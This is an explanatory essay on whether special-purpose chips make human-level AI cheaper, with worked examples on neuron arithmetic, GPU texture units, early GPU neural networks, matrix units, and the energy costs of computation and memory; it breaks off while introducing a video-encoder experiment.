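# Special-purpose hardware for neural networks and the cost of human-level AI

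## The claim, and what is needed to judge it

A special-purpose chip is designed for one kind of computation. A general-purpose processor, such as the central processing unit (CPU) of a laptop, can run any program by fetching instructions from memory and executing them. A special-purpose chip is less flexible, but it does its job faster, with less electricity or for less money. Neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems, seem well suited to such chips because they consist largely of multiplications and additions repeated billions of times. If special-purpose chips could run these operations for a tenth or a thousandth of the usual cost, then human-level AI, meaning a system that does intellectual work about as well as a person, would be much cheaper than forecasts based on ordinary computers imply.

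In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected cheap machines to match the brain in the 2020s. Moravec rated animals, people and machines by the smallest universal computer that could imitate them, but added that a universal machine may use ten or more times the resources of one specialised for the task. One example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its 256 chess chips let it examine 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have had to execute about 3 trillion instructions a second to match it. The general-purpose part of Deep Blue executed about 1 billion. The chess chips therefore made Deep Blue equivalent to a computer 3,000 times as fast as its general-purpose part, but they were useless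 for anything except chess.

The tenfold figure is a round guess, and Moravec gave no derivation for it. His *Power and Presence* (1998), a preview of the matching book chapter, gives the figure simply as "ten times". Jacob Cannell later considered the same question and estimated that CPUs are inefficient by a factor of around 10,000.

Moravec's first readers noticed that his forecast left out specialised hardware. In the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg asked about special-purpose hardware for neural modelling, but Moravec's reply did not address the question. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, objected that Moravec had assumed the cheap machine must be general-purpose. Clemmensen granted that specialised machines had mostly been more trouble than they were worth, because general-purpose ones caught up while engineers were still writing the tools. Moravec conceded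 that specialisation had been worthwhile for modems and graphics hardware, but thought that "even there the advantage may be fleeting". The advantage was fleeting for modems but not for graphics hardware. The graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that runs many identical calculations at once, is now the usual hardware for AI.

Spelled out, the argument for cheap human-level AI on special hardware has four premises:

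1. Human-level AI consists mostly of a few operations, repeated many times.
2. Circuits built for known operations perform them far more cheaply than programmable circuits do.
3. Designers will know the operations, and the operations will stay the same, for long enough to build the circuits and earn back the expense.
4. These operations make up most of the cost of running the AI.

Premise 1 is about how often the operations occur and premise 4 is about what they cost, and the two can differ a good deal.

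A counter-claim is that learning and self-improvement need hardware that can run new algorithms. On this view, a system that improves by changing its own methods would get little use out of a circuit that can only run the old ones.

### What a neural network computes

The unit of a neural network is the artificial neuron, a loose imitation of a nerve cell. It computes a weighted sum and then a simple non-linear function, as Sze, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks*, explain. The neuron has one weight, a number, for each of its inputs. It multiplies every input by its weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a function f. With three inputs x, three weights w and a bias b, the output is

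y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

Suppose a neuron has inputs of 0.5, 2 and 1, weights of 0.8, −0.3 and 0.6, and a bias of 0.1. The running total starts at the bias, 0.1. Adding 0.8 × 0.5 makes it 0.5, adding −0.3 × 2 makes it −0.1, and adding 0.6 × 1 makes it 0.5 again. Each of these steps, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to the running total, is called a multiply-accumulate. A common choice of f leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so this neuron outputs 0.5. If the third weight were −0.6, the total would be −0.7 and the output would be zero. Without the kink in f, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer.

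A layer is a set of neurons that all read the same inputs, each with its own weights. With 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a layer performs 4,096 × 4,096 multiply-accumulates, about 16.8 million, but applies f only 4,096 times. This size is realistic, since *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives 4,096 as the internal width of Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. Each weight takes part in about one multiply-accumulate per token (a unit of text, about a short word), so the whole model needs about eight billion per token, roughly as many as 480 such layers perform. Engineers often count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, as *Multi-Level Modeling of Large Language Model Inference Latency and Energy* (2026) does, which brings the layer to 33.6 million operations. Comparing chips therefore requires checking which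 convention each figure uses. Computing a layer's weighted sums is a matrix multiplication, and it appears under that name in most measurements.

Inference is running a trained network with its weights held fixed. Training is the search for good weights. Suppose the output for the three inputs above should have been 1 instead of 0.5. Training works out how the error depends on each weight, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. For this neuron, with the usual squared error, the step is the shortfall (0.5) times the input times a small constant, say 0.1. If the bias stays fixed, the weights move to 0.825, −0.2 and 0.65, and the output rises to about 0.76.

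In a network of many layers, a procedure called backpropagation passes the errors backwards from layer to layer. Sze and colleagues note that its form is very similar to that of inference, so it too is mostly multiplying and adding. But the chip must also store each layer's intermediate results until the errors come back, and keep the weights in rewritable memory. Backpropagation also generally needs more precise arithmetic than inference does.

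Learning of this kind changes the numbers but not the procedure, so in principle a fixed circuit could carry it out. The brain itself may use as few as two or three learning rules, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). The counter-claim therefore applies mainly to systems that invent better training procedures.

### Counting operations and counting time

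Premise 1 is well supported for existing AI. *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (Dean, 2019) describes most models as different compositions of a "relatively small handful of operations". *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) gives a short list for language models. It names matrix multiplication, attention (the step that relates each token to the others), a routine that sends tokens to different sub-networks, and the sampling of the next token. It is less certain that human-level AI will use only these operations. In *Comments on “The Singularity is Nowhere Near”*, Steven Byrnes points out that today's chips are designed around matrix multiplication and that nobody has designed chips for more brain-like algorithms. Such algorithms might also consist of a few repeated operations, but different ones.

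Premise 4 needs more care. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) profiled the training of BERT, an early language model, on Nvidia GPUs. Matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the running time. The remaining steps took 39% of the time because they do very little calculation for each number they fetch from memory.

A standard formula, Amdahl's law, turns such shares into a ceiling. If some operations take a share p of the running time and a new circuit performs them s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

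1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p at 0.61, a tenfold faster multiplier speeds up the whole job 2.2 times. An infinitely fast one would manage 2.6.

Newer measurements leave somewhat more room for speedup. In *PipeWeave*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) timed inference on a model with 32 billion weights, spread over four GPUs. While the model processed its prompt, matrix multiplication took 73% of the time, attention 8%, and exchanging results between GPUs 12%. While it generated tokens, matrix multiplication took 65% and attention 18%. If matrix multiplication took no time, generation would speed up less than threefold, or nearly sixfold if attention took no time either.

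These ceilings apply to gains over a GPU, so they are a weaker objection to the overall argument. Current GPUs already contain special units for matrix multiplication. A CPU lacks these units, so multiplication would presumably take a larger share of the time and the possible gain would be larger. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the bottleneck they found partly to how fast multiplication had become.

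Other steps become more important in the same way. *TriGen* (2026) reports measurements on five language models in which the share of time spent on non-linear operations rose from 4.9% to 20.5% as the input grew from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Attention needs many exponentials, and according to *Integrated electro-optic attention nonlinearities for transformers* (2026), the throughput for exponentials is 512 times lower than for multiply-accumulates on Nvidia's GB200 and 256 times lower on the GB300. Designers can build circuits for exponentials too, so the operations worth building hardware for include a few besides multiplication and addition.

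Memory is the harder limit. At two bytes per weight, the 4,096 by 4,096 layer has 33.6 million bytes of weights, and a model writing a single stream of text uses each weight once per token before fetching the next. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) explains that reading weights then accounts for most of the bytes moved by the model's matrix multiplications. Wang and colleagues found that arithmetic limits how fast GPUs read a prompt, while memory bandwidth limits how fast they write tokens. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move bytes between memory and its arithmetic circuits. Faster multipliers alone would mostly sit idle during writing, so a specialised chip also has to fetch weights faster or avoid fetching them.

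### What each kind of chip can still change

Hardware ranges from fully general to fully specialised. In the university lecture *Domain-Specific Architecture I*, Alameldeen and Shriraman (2024) order the main types as CPU, GPU, reprogrammable logic and application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC). Two further types matter for neural networks: accelerators, and chips with one trained model built in.

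| Type | What manufacture fixes | What the owner can still change |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | The machinery for fetching and executing instructions | The whole program |
| GPU | Many identical arithmetic units, plus some single-job parts | The whole program, though only highly repetitive work runs well |
| Accelerator | Circuits for the common operations of neural networks | The network, its weights and the order of operations |
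| Reprogrammable logic (FPGA) | A grid of small logic blocks and switches | The circuit itself, at some cost in speed and area |
| ASIC | One procedure | The data, and any settings the designers provided |
| Hardwired-model chip | One procedure and one trained model's weights | The input, and whatever small memory the designers left writable |

This order is only approximate. Reprogrammable logic is more flexible than an accelerator, since its owner can turn it into a different circuit, but this flexibility makes its circuits slower and bulkier. Engineers also often call any custom chip an ASIC, including accelerators. Strictly, an ASIC has one use and can't be programmed for anything else, whereas an accelerator, as Dean describes it, can be programmed as long as the program combines mostly linear-algebra operations.

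Giving up programmability saves so much because fetching and interpreting one instruction takes 10 to 4,000 times the energy of a simple operation such as an addition, according to *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, a 2020 survey by William Dally, Yatish Turakhia and Song Han. Hardware further down the table has less of this overhead, but its designers must commit to more in advance, which is the difficulty with premise 3. A chip takes 18 to 24 months to design, make and install, by Dean's account, and then has to serve for at least three years to be worth the money, so its designers have to guess what the field will need two to five years ahead.

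Special-purpose machines also have to stay ahead of general-purpose ones. Moravec recalled in the 1998 exchange that special-purpose computers for robot vision always took about five years to become usable. Ordinary computers were doubling in performance every year in the late 1990s, so a tenfold lead lasted 3.3 years and was gone before anyone could use it. Dean cites an expectation that CPU performance will now double only every 20 years, which would make a tenfold lead over the CPU last more than 60 years. But the more relevant competitor today is the next GPU, and GPUs improve much faster than that.

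### Speed, energy and money

"Ten times the resources" could refer to time, electricity or dollars, and a chip's advantage can differ greatly among the three. Dally, Turakhia and Han give an extreme case, a circuit for comparing gene sequences. It completes one step of the comparison in a single clock cycle, where a CPU takes about 37, and uses 26,000 times less energy doing so. Thousands of copies working in parallel make the whole comparison 150,000 times faster. The spread was smaller for Google's first neural network accelerator, which Dean reports was 15 to 30 times faster than the CPUs and GPUs of its day and performed 30 to 80 times more operations per second for each watt.

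Speed can mean throughput, the number of tokens a chip produces per second for all its users together, or latency, the time one user waits. Serving many requests at once, known as batching, lets the chip use each weight it fetches for many requests. Wang and colleagues found that larger batches raised throughput, with diminishing returns, but made each user wait longer. A chip that looks much better on latency may be only slightly better on throughput, or worse.

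Money is ultimately the measure that matters for the cost of human-level AI. Bostrom argued in a 2000 postscript that computing power per dollar is a better guide than processor speed to when advanced AI will arrive. The two had risen together until then, but he noted that they might stop doing so. Energy use affects the cost through the electricity bill, and chip speed affects it through the number of chips a job needs. Specialisation adds a one-time design cost, which the maker has to pay before producing the first chip. If that cost were $100 million, it would add $100,000 to the price of each chip in a run of a thousand, and $100 in a run of a million.

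## What graphics and texture units compute, and how far it resembles a neural network

Video games created a market of millions of buyers for graphics chips, which kept the design cost per chip low. By 2005 a high-end graphics card cost $200 to $500, according to *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (Steinkraus, Buck and Simard). These cards were special-purpose hardware for drawing, which needs much of the same arithmetic as a neural network. The parts of the GPU that later became programmable match that arithmetic most closely. The texture unit, which is still a fixed circuit, computes a weighted sum that resembles a neuron's but can't be used in place of the neuron's sum.

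### How a GPU draws a pixel

Games build their scenes from triangles. To draw one, the GPU first works out where its corners fall on the screen. Each corner has three coordinates, x, y and z, and the software adds a fourth that always equals 1. The GPU multiplies these four numbers by a 4 × 4 matrix that describes how the object and the camera are placed. Suppose the top row of the matrix is 0, −1, 0, 5 and the corner lies at (2, 1, 0). Its new x is then

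0 × 2 + (−1) × 1 + 0 × 0 + 5 × 1 = 4

The other rows give the other coordinates in the same way. Each row computes what a neuron computes before applying f, with the first three numbers as weights and the 5 as a bias. Ilie explains in *Optical Character Recognition on Graphics Hardware* that neural network programmers often treat the bias this way too, as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Unlike a neuron, the GPU then divides the results by the distance from the camera, so that far objects look smaller.

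Lighting resembles a neural network even more closely. A simple rule multiplies the direction the surface faces by the direction of the light, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products. This is a dot product, the same operation as a neuron's weighted sum. A surface facing (0, 0, 1) with light from (0.6, 0, 0.8) gets a brightness of 0.8. If the surface faces away from the light, the total is negative and the rule replaces it with zero, since a surface can't be darker than unlit. The example neuron in the previous section used the same function, f, to replace negative totals with zero.

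Next the GPU breaks the triangle into pixels and finds the matching position in a texture for each pixel. A texture is an image, such as a picture of bricks, that the GPU lays over the surface (Doggett, 2012, *Texture Caches*). Its elements are called texels, to distinguish them from the pixels of the screen. The texture unit fetches the texels nearest to the position and mixes them into one colour, which the GPU combines with the lighting.

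The last step, blending, combines the new colour with the colour already at that pixel. The GPU multiplies each colour by a chosen factor and adds the results. For a half-transparent window, both factors are 0.5.

Early graphics cards had fixed circuits for all of these steps. By the early 2000s manufacturers had made two of them programmable. The GPU runs a small program called a vertex shader for every corner, and another called a pixel shader for every pixel. Texture filtering, the mixing of neighbouring texels, stayed in fixed circuits because it is regular and frequent. Doggett notes that a shader can filter textures whose number format the fixed circuit doesn't support, but at much lower performance.

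### The texture unit as a neuron

The standard kind of texture filtering, bilinear filtering, mixes four texels. Let α be the horizontal distance of the position from the left-hand texels, as a fraction of the gap between texels, and β the vertical distance from the top ones. The formula in AMD's *Texture fetching*, a page of documentation for programmers, is then

result = (1−α)(1−β) × top left + α(1−β) × top right + (1−α)β × bottom left + αβ × bottom right

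Suppose the top texels hold 10 and 20, the bottom ones 30 and 40, α is 0.25 and β is 0.5. The weights come to 0.375, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.125, and the result is

0.375 × 10 + 0.125 × 20 + 0.375 × 30 + 0.125 × 40 = 22.5

This is a weighted sum of four inputs, as in a neuron with no bias. According to Doggett, designers aim for a texture unit that completes one such sum per clock cycle. A GPU has many texture units working in parallel. If the weights could take any values, texture units would have been fast hardware for neural networks decades ago.

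But training cannot set the weights, because the circuit calculates them from the position. All four depend on only two free values, α and β. The weights therefore always sum to 1, none is negative, and top left times bottom right always equals top right times bottom left. The circuit cannot reproduce a neuron with weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, even though these sum to 1, because 0.4 × 0.4 is 0.16 and 0.1 × 0.1 is 0.01. Trilinear filtering is even more restricted, because it mixes eight texels using weights that depend on only three free values.

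*Using a Texture Unit for General Purpose Computing*, a US patent application by Lee, Smelyanskiy and colleagues (2011), describes a way around this, in which the processor scales the texture unit's result and adds a correction. The printed formula for the correction has small errors, but the method works once they are fixed. Suppose the wanted weights are a and b for the top two texels and c and d for the bottom two. The processor requests a lookup with α = b/(a+b) and β = c/(a+c), and multiplies the result by (a+b)(a+c)/a. This gives the correct weights for three of the texels. The correction then adds the bottom right texel multiplied by the remaining weight, d − bc/a.

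For weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, both fractions are 0.2. With the same four texels as before, the lookup returns 16, and scaling by 0.625 gives 10. Adding the correction of 0.375 × 40, or 15, gives 25, the same as applying the four weights directly. The texture unit saves little work, because the processor still has to prepare the fractions and do two multiplications, compared with four multiplications for the direct sum.

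Lee and colleagues also proposed changing the circuit itself. A bilinear filter consists of three mixers, each combining two numbers in a given proportion. One mixes the top pair, one mixes the bottom pair, and the third mixes their results. In an ordinary texture unit, the top and bottom mixers must use the same proportion. If each mixer had its own proportion, and a multiplier scaled the total, the circuit could apply any four positive weights. It would handle a negative weight by flipping the sign of the texel. The circuit needed for a neuron is therefore only slightly different from a texture unit, but a texture unit's fixed circuit can't be changed after manufacture.

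A neuron also has far more inputs than a bilinear filter, which combines four at a time. Each neuron in the previous section's layer sums 4,096 inputs, so the filter would need 1,024 lookups, and another part of the chip would have to add up the results. The four inputs of each lookup must also be next to each other in the texture, because the lookup position determines both which texels the unit reads and how it weights them.

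Precision is also limited. An answer in the Nvidia forum thread *"Interpolant" precision on a texture read with linear interpolation?* confirms that α and β can take only 256 values on every GPU that runs CUDA, Nvidia's system for general programming. A fraction of 0.3 becomes 77/256, about 0.3008. This is probably the least serious of the problems for inference, since many trained networks work with coarse weights. Ilie considered 8 bits usually enough for a network's weights, and 8 bits also allow 256 values.

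The restriction on weights also explains part of the texture unit's speed. The unit calculates its weights from a position, so it never has to fetch them from memory. A network with learned weights can't avoid memory fetches this way.

Texture units are better suited to the non-linear function f. A programmer can calculate f in advance at evenly spaced points and store the values as a one-dimensional texture. Looking up a position between two points then returns a mixture of the two nearest values. If the table has N entries and covers inputs from 0 to R, the position for an input x is

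(N − 1)/R × x + 0.5

according to *附录J纹理获取*, a Chinese translation of the texture appendix in Nvidia's programming guide. The 0.5 is there because the centre of the first texel lies half a step in from the edge.

A common choice of f in older networks was the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Its values at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.500, 0.731, 0.881, 0.953 and 0.982. For an input of 1.5, a table of these five values returns 0.806, halfway between 0.731 and 0.881. The true value is 0.818. Spacing the points four times as closely would cut the largest error about sixteenfold. The lookup replaces an exponential and a division, but other circuits still have to do the layer's multiply-accumulates, which are far more numerous.

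### Neural networks disguised as pictures

Before Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, programmers who wanted to use a GPU for non-graphics calculations had to express them as drawing. Larsen and McAllister (2001), in *Fast Matrix Multiplies Using Graphics Hardware*, multiplied two matrices this way using only fixed circuits. They drew a stack of rectangles, each the size of the result. Every rectangle carried two textures, one with a column of the first matrix repeated across its width and one with a row of the second repeated down its height. The GPU multiplied the two textures together, and blending added each rectangle to those below it. Each pixel in the finished picture represented one entry of the product matrix, with brighter pixels for larger numbers.

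This is multiply-accumulate built from texturing and blending, without bilinear weights. Probably in about 2002, Ilie designed but never built a character-recognition network on the same principle, with lookup tables in textures for f. Graphics hardware of the time was badly suited to long sums, because colours had only 8 bits of precision and any total above full white stayed at full white. Scaling down every product beforehand prevented this but lost some of that precision. Ilie reported that the matrix method was about as fast as a standard CPU library, which worked at 32 bits, and concluded that a CPU was preferable for the time being.

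Pixel shaders removed most of these obstacles because they let programmers write the multiplications themselves. In *GPU implementation of neural networks*, Oh and Jung (2004) ran a network that marks which pixels of an image belong to text. Its inputs were grey values from an 11 × 11 window around each pixel. They gathered many windows into one matrix and the network's weights into another, stored both as textures, and had the GPU draw a rectangle over the whole screen. For the pixel in row i and column j, the shader read row i of the weights and column j of the inputs and summed the products. Another drawing pass added the biases and applied the sigmoid.

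The GPU was 22 times as fast as the CPU. It spent 88% of its time creating the textures, and the arithmetic alone ran more than 190 times as fast as the entire CPU program. Applying the sigmoid took as long as the matrix multiplication, although it involves far fewer operations. Oh and Jung don't describe how well they had tuned the CPU program, and the speedup depends a good deal on that.

Steinkraus and colleagues made a more careful comparison in 2005. They trained a two-layer network to recognise handwritten digits, using about twenty shaders to run the network, pass the errors back and update the weights. Since a shader working on one pixel can't read its neighbours' results, long sums took several passes, each partly adding up the results of the one before. The weights stayed on the graphics card because the connection to the CPU was slow. Even so, arithmetic replaced this connection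 as the main limit on speed only when the network had at least 300 hidden neurons.

They also found that precision mattered more for training than for inference. An ATI card with 24-bit arithmetic recognised digits as accurately as the CPU when the network had been trained elsewhere, but networks trained on the card made about twice as many errors. Training adds up many tiny corrections, and 24-bit numbers near 1 can only change in steps of about 1/65,000, so smaller corrections tend to be lost to rounding. An Nvidia card with 32-bit arithmetic trained as accurately as the CPU.

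In 2006, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard extended the approach to convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image. Their *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* turns each convolution into a matrix multiplication, which both a GPU and a well-tuned CPU library can run.

| Experiment | GPU speed against a basic CPU program | GPU speed against a tuned CPU program |
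|---|---|---|
| Oh and Jung, finding text | 22 times | not measured |
| Steinkraus and colleagues, training with 1,000 hidden neurons | 3.3 times | 1.5 times |
| Steinkraus and colleagues, running the same network | 3.4 times | 3.1 times |
| *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, character recognition | 3.1 to 4.1 times | about 1.3 times |

The last column shows the GPU's gain divided by the gain from tuned CPU code. Most of these ratios are small, and with only 200 hidden neurons the tuned CPU code trained faster than the Nvidia card. One reason may be that matrix multiplication ran poorly on these GPUs. *Understanding the Efficiency of GPU Algorithms for Matrix-Matrix Multiplication* (2004) found that even near-optimal implementations were inefficient, although the task looked ideal for a GPU.

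So early graphics cards gave neural networks far less than a thousandfold advantage. Steinkraus and colleagues still preferred them to chips built for machine learning. They wrote that choosing such chips "typically ends up in disaster because of cost, obsolescence, and poor software", and one of them had seen several such failures, with analog chips, reprogrammable logic and parallel computers. A graphics card was cheap, and its successor would run the same code faster. The latest generation had already doubled the speed of their program.

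### From shaders to matrix units

CUDA gave programmers direct access to the arithmetic units that ran the shaders, so they no longer had to express their computations in terms of triangles and colours. Around 2010, Scherer, Schulz and Behnke used it to speed up the training of convolutional networks by two orders of magnitude (*Accelerating large-scale convolutional neural networks with parallel graphics multiprocessors*). The shader experiments had achieved much smaller speedups, but faster GPUs and a different baseline must account for part of the difference.

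The texture units contributed little to deep learning. InformIT's excerpt from the programming manual *The CUDA Handbook* says that texture support in CUDA could not have been justified if the hardware had not already existed for graphics. Many CUDA programs never use the texture units. Others read data through them only for their cache, a small fast memory close to the arithmetic circuits, and do not use their filtering. Doggett wrote in 2012 that even the cache no longer offered much advantage, and that the filtering circuits were useful outside graphics only to programs that needed the same kind of filtering.

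In 2017, Nvidia's Volta chips introduced tensor cores, fixed circuits that multiply two 4 × 4 matrices and add the product to a third. Each step performs 64 multiply-accumulates and uses each number from the two multiplied matrices four times, so the unit fetches less data per multiplication than a shader that handles one pair of numbers at a time. The numbers in both matrices can be chosen freely, a property the texture unit lacks. AMD calls its version matrix cores, and Fujieda and Harada, who work at AMD, describe these units as the key to inference performance on GPUs in *Patch-Based Generalized Neural Texture Upscaling* (2026).

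A shader can do something different for every pixel, though this slows it down. A matrix unit carries out one multiplication for a whole group of pixels or other items at once, so it works well only if the whole group uses the same weights. Language models meet this condition easily because every token passes through the same layers.

### Small networks in place of textures

Since matrix units became common, graphics researchers have been using them to run small neural networks inside the drawing process, mainly to reduce the memory that textures take up. Belcour and Benyoub (2025) point out in *Hardware Accelerated Neural Block Texture Compression with Cooperative Vectors* that some games occupy more than 100 gigabytes, most of it textures. A realistic material needs several textures, for properties such as colour, roughness and the fine tilt of the surface, which can add up to nine numbers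 per texel. These numbers are related, since a scratch in metal tends to show in all of them. Neural texture compression exploits this by training a small network to reconstruct all nine from a more compact set of learned numbers.

Belcour and Benyoub's version stores the learned numbers as four ordinary compressed textures. For each pixel, the texture unit looks up the position in each texture and filters the texels as usual. This yields twelve numbers, which go into a network with one hidden layer of 16 to 64 neurons. The network outputs the material's nine properties. A set of textures with 4,096 × 4,096 texels takes 28 megabytes this way. Uncompressed, at one byte per number and including the usual smaller copies for distant surfaces, it would take about 200 megabytes.

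Here the texture unit does become part of a neural network, because the texels are now the learned numbers and the bilinear weights act as the inputs. It therefore no longer matters that those weights come from the position. Training can adjust the texels through the filter, since each one affects the result in proportion to its weight. In the example with α at 0.25 and β at 0.5, the top left texel would receive 0.375 of any correction. Belcour and Benyoub imitated the texture unit in software during training so that the errors could pass back through it.

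The matrix units make the method fast enough for games. One test scene took 13 milliseconds when shaders ran the network with ordinary arithmetic, which is most of the time a game has for each frame at 60 frames per second. With matrix units it took 0.55 milliseconds. The speedup depended strongly on the size of the network: with 16 hidden neurons the matrix units were at best about twice as fast, and with 64 they were 20 to 46 times as fast on the two GPUs tested. These ratios don't isolate the contribution of the matrix circuits, because something other than multiplication was slowing the shaders. Going from 16 to 64 neurons quadruples the arithmetic, but it made the shader version 13 to 33 times slower. The shaders probably ran out of fast storage for intermediate values.

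The need for shared weights is a problem because each material normally has its own network and neighbouring pixels often show different materials. Belcour and Benyoub sort the pixels into groups that use the same network before running it. Matai, Ikeda and colleagues (2026), in *Thread-Efficient Decoding for Neural Texture Compression*, instead let similar textures share a network. Sharing made decoding up to 8.48 times faster on an AMD card but reduced image fidelity. With 586 textures, average fidelity fell from 34.07 decibels to 33.18 with 20 shared networks and to 32.61 with one. To speed up compression, Belcour (2026), in *Neural Texture Compression using Hypernetworks*, trained one large network to produce the compressed textures and the small network's weights directly. The trained network does this in 2.4 seconds per material, compared with 14 minutes for the earlier method.

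Filtering and networks also work together in three dimensions. *Beyond UV Mapping* (2026) stores learned numbers at the corners of small cubes around an object's surface. It mixes the numbers from a cube's eight corners and then runs a small network once on the mixture, instead of running the network once per corner and mixing the eight colours.

Fujieda and Harada put a network into the texture lookup to add detail that the stored texture lacks. The network reads a patch of 3 × 3 texels and outputs four texels that represent the middle one at twice the resolution. It starts with the bilinearly filtered texels and learns only the fine detail to add to them. Because the same network serves every texture in every game, neighbouring pixels always share its weights. On one set of colour textures, it reduced a standard measure of visible difference from the original to 0.075, compared with 0.193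 for bilinear filtering. The layer sizes imply about 534,000 multiply-accumulates per patch, while bilinear filtering needs 48 for the same four texels.

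## Where the savings from specialised hardware come from

A computer uses most of its energy on work other than arithmetic, such as fetching instructions and moving numbers. Specialised hardware does less of this work and also uses less energy for each arithmetic operation.

### What each step costs

Engineers measure this energy use in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. Horowitz compiled the figures that chip designers usually quote in *Computing's energy problem (and what we can do about it)* (2014), and *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) repeats them. The table adds figures for integers from *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) and one for instructions from a 2023 talk by Dally, of Nvidia. All the figures are for chips made with 45-nanometre (nm) technology.

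| Step | Energy in pJ |
|---|---|
| Adding two 16-bit integers | 0.18 |
| Multiplying two 16-bit integers | 0.62 |
| One operation on floating-point numbers, which can have fractions | 0.4 to 3.7 |
| Fetching and decoding one GPU instruction, and fetching its inputs | 30 |
| One read from a cache | 10 to 100 |
| Reading 64 bits from memory outside the chip | 1,300 to 2,600 |

Later chip generations have improved the energy efficiency of arithmetic more than that of memory. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, cite figures from Google engineers for the step from 45 nm to 7 nm. The energy used fell by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3 for arithmetic and 1.3 to 2.4 for small on-chip memories, but did not change for reaching outside memory over a conventional connection. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts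 a 16-bit floating-point operation at about 0.15 pJ and a read from outside memory at about 5 pJ per bit. Fetching a 16-bit weight therefore takes about 80 pJ, more than 500 times as much energy as an operation on it.

### Fewer instructions and smaller circuits

Before a processor can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and read the numbers from its registers, the small stores next to the arithmetic circuits. In Dally's figures, this overhead uses 30 pJ and a 16-bit multiply-accumulate uses 1.5 pJ. A circuit that only does multiply-accumulates needs no instructions. Removing all the overhead would cut the total from 31.5 pJ to 1.5 pJ, a factor of 21. The real saving is somewhat smaller, because a fixed circuit still uses energy to fetch its inputs.

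A programmable chip can achieve most of this saving by doing more work per instruction. A single instruction to Nvidia's tensor cores starts a matrix multiplication that takes 110 pJ, so the instruction overhead adds only about a quarter to the energy of the arithmetic. Eliminating this remaining overhead would save about a fifth of the total energy.

Lower precision makes the multiplier circuit smaller. Binary multiplication works like long multiplication on paper. Every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so halving the digits in both numbers cuts the work to about a quarter. *Dark Memory* gives 20 pJ for a 64-bit floating-point multiplication, 32 times the figure for 16-bit integers. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and take less time to move. NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a conference keynote, attributes a factor of about 16 in the growth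 of its GPUs' peak speed to new number formats. The main change was from 32 bits to 8, which cuts the multiplication work to about a sixteenth.

Designers who know what a chip will compute can also choose the precision of each step separately. According to *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025), Google's second AI chip multiplied 16-bit numbers but added the products in 32 bits. This made the multipliers smaller and gave the same results as Google's existing software.

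If one of the two numbers never changes, the multiplier can shrink further. Multiplying a binary number by 8 moves its digits three places, which takes only wires. Multiplying by 10 takes one addition, since 10x = 8x + 2x. A simple general-purpose 8-bit multiplier must handle any number, so it adds up eight shifted copies, which takes seven additions. An average 8-bit constant has four ones in binary, so multiplying by it takes three additions, about half as many, but every weight needs its own circuit. Constant weights save more energy than the simpler arithmetic does because they never have to be fetched from memory, and this is the main attraction of a hardwired-model chip.

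More circuits fit on a piece of silicon if they are smaller. *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips* (Hameed, Qadeer et al., 2011) compares two ways of compressing high-definition video, after adjusting for differences in resolution and chip generation. An Intel Pentium 4 running highly tuned software compressed 11 frames per second on 122 square millimetres of silicon, while an ASIC compressed 30 frames per second on 8 square millimetres. The ASIC thus did about 42 times as much work per square millimetre and used about 1/500 as much energy per frame, so a buyer would save far more on electricity than on silicon.

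Power also limits how many circuits can run at once. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) estimated in *The Accelerator Wall* that a large 5 nm chip could do about 1,000 times the work of a small 45 nm one, but only about 300 times if limited to 800 watts. Designers often have to save energy before they can use the extra area.

### Keeping data close to the arithmetic

Reading a number from a larger memory takes more energy. According to *Dark Memory*, reading a 16-bit number takes 0.12 pJ from a store of 16 numbers and 11 pJ from a memory of about 32,000. Reading it from the larger memory takes 18 times as much energy as multiplying it. Designers therefore try to read each number from the large memory once and use it many times.

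Google's chips reuse data with a systolic array, a grid of 256 × 256 multipliers. In the usual arrangement, each cell holds one weight. The inputs enter at one edge and move one cell per clock cycle. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the product to a running total from the neighbouring cell, and passes on both the input and the total. Each input is read once and used in 256 multiplications, so a read that uses 11 pJ adds only 0.04 pJ to each multiplication. According to Jouppi, the grid reuses data more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead of each calculation more than tenfold. Other designs go further and calculate inside the memory.

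Weights also need to be reused, because fetching one from outside memory is worthwhile only if many inputs pass through the grid before the next weight replaces it.

### A processor turned into a video encoder

Hameed and colleagues measured how these savings combine in an experiment first published in 2010. They started with a chip of four simple processors running H.264, a standard method of video compression, and changed the hardware step by step until it resembled an ASIC.

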